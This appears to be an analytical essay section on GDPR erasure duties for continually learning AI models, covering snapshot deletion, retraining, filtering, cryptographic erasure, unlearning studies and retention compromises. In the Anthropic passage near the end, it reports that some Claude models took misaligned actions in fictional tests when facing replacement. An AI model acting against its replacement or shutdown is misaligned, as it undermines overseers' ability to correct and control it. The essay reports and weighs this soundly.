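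The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To call a model anonymous, a developer must show that two risks are insignificant for everyone whose data was used to train it. One is that somebody could extract a person's data from the model, including by statistical inference. The other is that the model could reveal the data in answer to a query, even if the user was not looking for it. When assessing these risks, regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

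Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the different position that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only mathematical relations between them. This argument has some merit, since nobody can open a file of weights and read a customer's address in it. But if a simple prompt reliably produces the address, how the model stores it matters little to the customer. The Board's case-by-case test therefore seems better, although it gives developers less certainty.

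An operator cannot show that its archived snapshots are anonymous by testing only the latest model. A model may reproduce a conversation easily just after learning from it and then gradually forget it as training continues, so the current version might pass the test while one from six weeks ago fails. Snapshots that include agent memory are simpler to assess, because they may contain the conversation word for word.

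*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on secure AI systems that process personal data, recommends that operators either vet an archived model thoroughly for privacy or protect it like raw personal data, which includes encrypting it, restricting access to it and eventually deleting it.

Under exceptions to the right to erasure, a company may keep data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim, or that EU or national law requires it to keep, such as the logs that the AI Act will require for at least six months. An American court order does not in itself create such a legal duty, which may explain why OpenAI's agreement with the publishers released it from keeping European data.

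### A deletion request after 200 updates

Suppose a company updates one shared model every five hours. A woman's conversations, which mention her address and an illness, are included in training from version 101 onward. At version 300, about 42 days later, she asks for deletion, and no exception applies. The company can delete her logs and remove her data from future training sets the same day. But tests show that someone could still extract her address from the weights, so the 200 versions from 101 to 300 contain her personal data.

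The GDPR normally gives the company a month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. If it keeps updating the model, it will add another 146 versions in that month, all descended from affected ones. It has several options:

| Response | Running model | The 200 stored versions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the snapshots only | Still affected | Gone | Loss of evidence and of versions to restore |
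| Delete them and return to version 100 | Clean | Gone | Also loses 42 days of learning |
| Retrain from version 100 without her data | Clean when finished | Still need deleting | About a month of extra computing |
| Filter the outputs | Still affected, but less likely to reveal her data | Still affected | No protection if someone steals the weights |
| Approximate unlearning | Uncertain | Still affected unless treated separately | Hard to verify |

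If the company stores only the differences between versions, deleting the list of differences for version 101 would also make it impossible to reconstruct the later versions that come before the next full copy.

Retraining gives the cleanest result. If replaying one update takes two hours, the company can replay 12 a day while the live model gains 4.8, so the gap of 200 updates shrinks by 7.2 a day and closes after about 28 days. Because other people will also ask for deletion, the company could run one replay each month and leave out the data of everyone who had asked by then. But the replayed versions would be poor evidence of past behaviour. If someone later sued over advice from version 250, the rebuilt version 250 would be a model that no customer had ever used.

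A filter is much quicker. The company could block her address within hours, which reduces the Board's second risk, that the model discloses it in answer to a query. The filter doesn't prevent extraction of the address from the weights. The company also has to keep her address, or something derived from it, to know what to block. Every restored snapshot would need the same filter.

If the woman's conversations had affected only her own memory store or personal add-on, the company could delete every copy without harming anyone else's service. If it had encrypted each customer's snapshots with a separate key, it could do this almost instantly by destroying her key. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* describes this method, called cryptographic erasure. All 200 copies, including forgotten backups, would become permanently unreadable, provided no copy of the key survived.

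### How well approximate unlearning works

Approximate unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One simple method reverses the sign in the ordinary training rule:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇L(z, θ_old),

where z is the data to forget. Each step increases the model's error on z. Too many such steps damage other abilities, so researchers usually add a constraint that preserves the model's performance on other data.

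This constraint can leave much of the knowledge in place. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested methods with such constraints and found that models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. This rose to 83% when the researchers stored each weight in four bits, a common way to make models smaller and cheaper to run.

This can happen because of rounding. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. If the compressed model stores weights only to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.3, and the change disappears. A company could pass a deletion test on its full model and then release a compressed version in which the deleted data reappears.

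Deeb and Roger used a different attack in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They trained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on other facts from the same set that could not be guessed from the first. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Unlearning had apparently made the facts harder to access without removing them.

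This result is particularly worrying for a system that keeps learning, because further training might revive the information by accident. Ordinary updates are less targeted than Deeb and Roger's attack, so the risk may be smaller. Both studies tested the removal of bodies of knowledge rather than one customer's conversations, and newer methods may do better. But an operator that claims its model has unlearned something should test the model immediately after the procedure and again after compression and further training.

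*Unlearning at Scale* demonstrates exact removal by replay, but only on models far smaller than Composer. For a shared model of Composer's size, the realistic options today are an expensive replay or a method that may leave the data recoverable.

### Theft, old faults and surveillance

Stored snapshots can also be stolen, and the company cannot delete or filter a stolen model. The number of snapshots matters less than how many places hold them and for how long, because a thief with one recent version gains little from 200 similar ones. Keeping backups in several places protects against accidental loss but increases the risk of theft. If each storage site had a 1% chance of a serious breach every year, one site would have about a 10% chance of a breach over ten years, and three independent sites would have about a 26% chance of at least one.

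A rollback can bring back old faults, and it would also undo the woman's deletion if the company had unlearned her data only in later versions. Operators therefore need to label each snapshot with its known faults and keep a list of deletions to apply after any restoration, before the system returns to use. The list should identify the affected data with as little personal information as possible.

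The privacy concern that Wilf-Townsend raises about continuous monitoring also applies to a dated series of snapshots of a personal instance, even if nobody was watching at the time. Suppose an assistant's memory gains an entry about a clinic on Tuesday and one about a divorce lawyer on Friday. Anyone who compares that week's snapshots can reconstruct part of the user's life. An auditor may only need to know whether the assistant still refuses dangerous requests, but the archive would also be valuable to an employer, a former partner or the police.

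People may also tell an assistant less if they think nothing is ever deleted. OpenAI made this point in its objection, and although it had an interest in doing so, the point is plausible. This would affect learning as well as privacy, because an assistant learns less about what its users need when they are guarded.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Some retention is voluntary. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models in significant internal use. Anthropic still retires models from public use, so the promise does not guarantee that customers will have access to them.

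Anthropic gives several reasons to worry about retiring models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value the character or abilities of a particular model, and researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. More speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Keeping the weights lets Anthropic make a retired model available again if it later decides to.

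The research benefit is the most relevant to auditing, because a preserved model gives auditors a fixed point for measuring later change. The argument about replacement is harder to assess, since storing a model's weights may not change how it behaves when it expects to be shut down. The argument about moral status depends on unsettled questions, but if deletion might be a serious wrong and storage costs little, keeping the weights is a reasonable precaution.

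For a system that learns continually, the promise to keep the weights of released models would need more detail. It does not cover complete snapshots, and it is unclear whether each of 1,750 updates a year would count as a released model. A promise to keep a model indefinitely could also conflict with a regulator's order to erase it, so companies that make similar commitments should state in advance that such an order takes priority.

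### What each compromise gives up

Retention limits are the simplest compromise. A company might keep every snapshot for three months, then delete it unless someone had reported harm. This would limit surveillance and theft. But people injured by a product in the EU may have ten years or more to claim, and a short limit would leave many of them without the version that harmed them.

Sealed storage keeps the evidence but restricts who can open it. OpenAI's separate system for the preserved conversations worked roughly this way. Users can no longer have their data erased, and they must trust both the company's security and the terms of the seal, which can change. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over the preserved data "at this time", which left open the possibility that it would do so later. A stronger seal would divide the key between the company and an independent body,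 so that neither could open the archive alone. This would slow an emergency rollback, so the company would need to keep recent snapshots outside the seal.

Limiting access to auditors or courts allows an investigation without making the material public. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes giving the publishers the 20 million conversations with identifying details removed and under controls on copying and printing. This still exposes strangers' conversations to the other side's lawyers and experts. The 19 billion redactions show that a company can also protect people's privacy so thoroughly that nobody can use the evidence. For a learning system, the operator could run an auditor's tests on a sealed snapshot and release only the results. The auditor would see less private material but would find it harder to notice something unexpected.

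A company could also keep a random sample of its records. If it kept one conversation in a thousand, the loss of privacy would be small, and the sample would still show common changes in behaviour. But if a fault had affected 50 conversations, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

For shared weights, the most effective compromise may be to delay training. A company that trained only on conversations at least 30 days old could leave out any that users had deleted by then, so those conversations would never reach a checkpoint. Later deletion requests would still need one of the other remedies. Composer could not easily adopt this delay because its training method needs fresh responses to the current version. A company would have to weigh the benefit of learning within hours against the difficulty of deleting data later.
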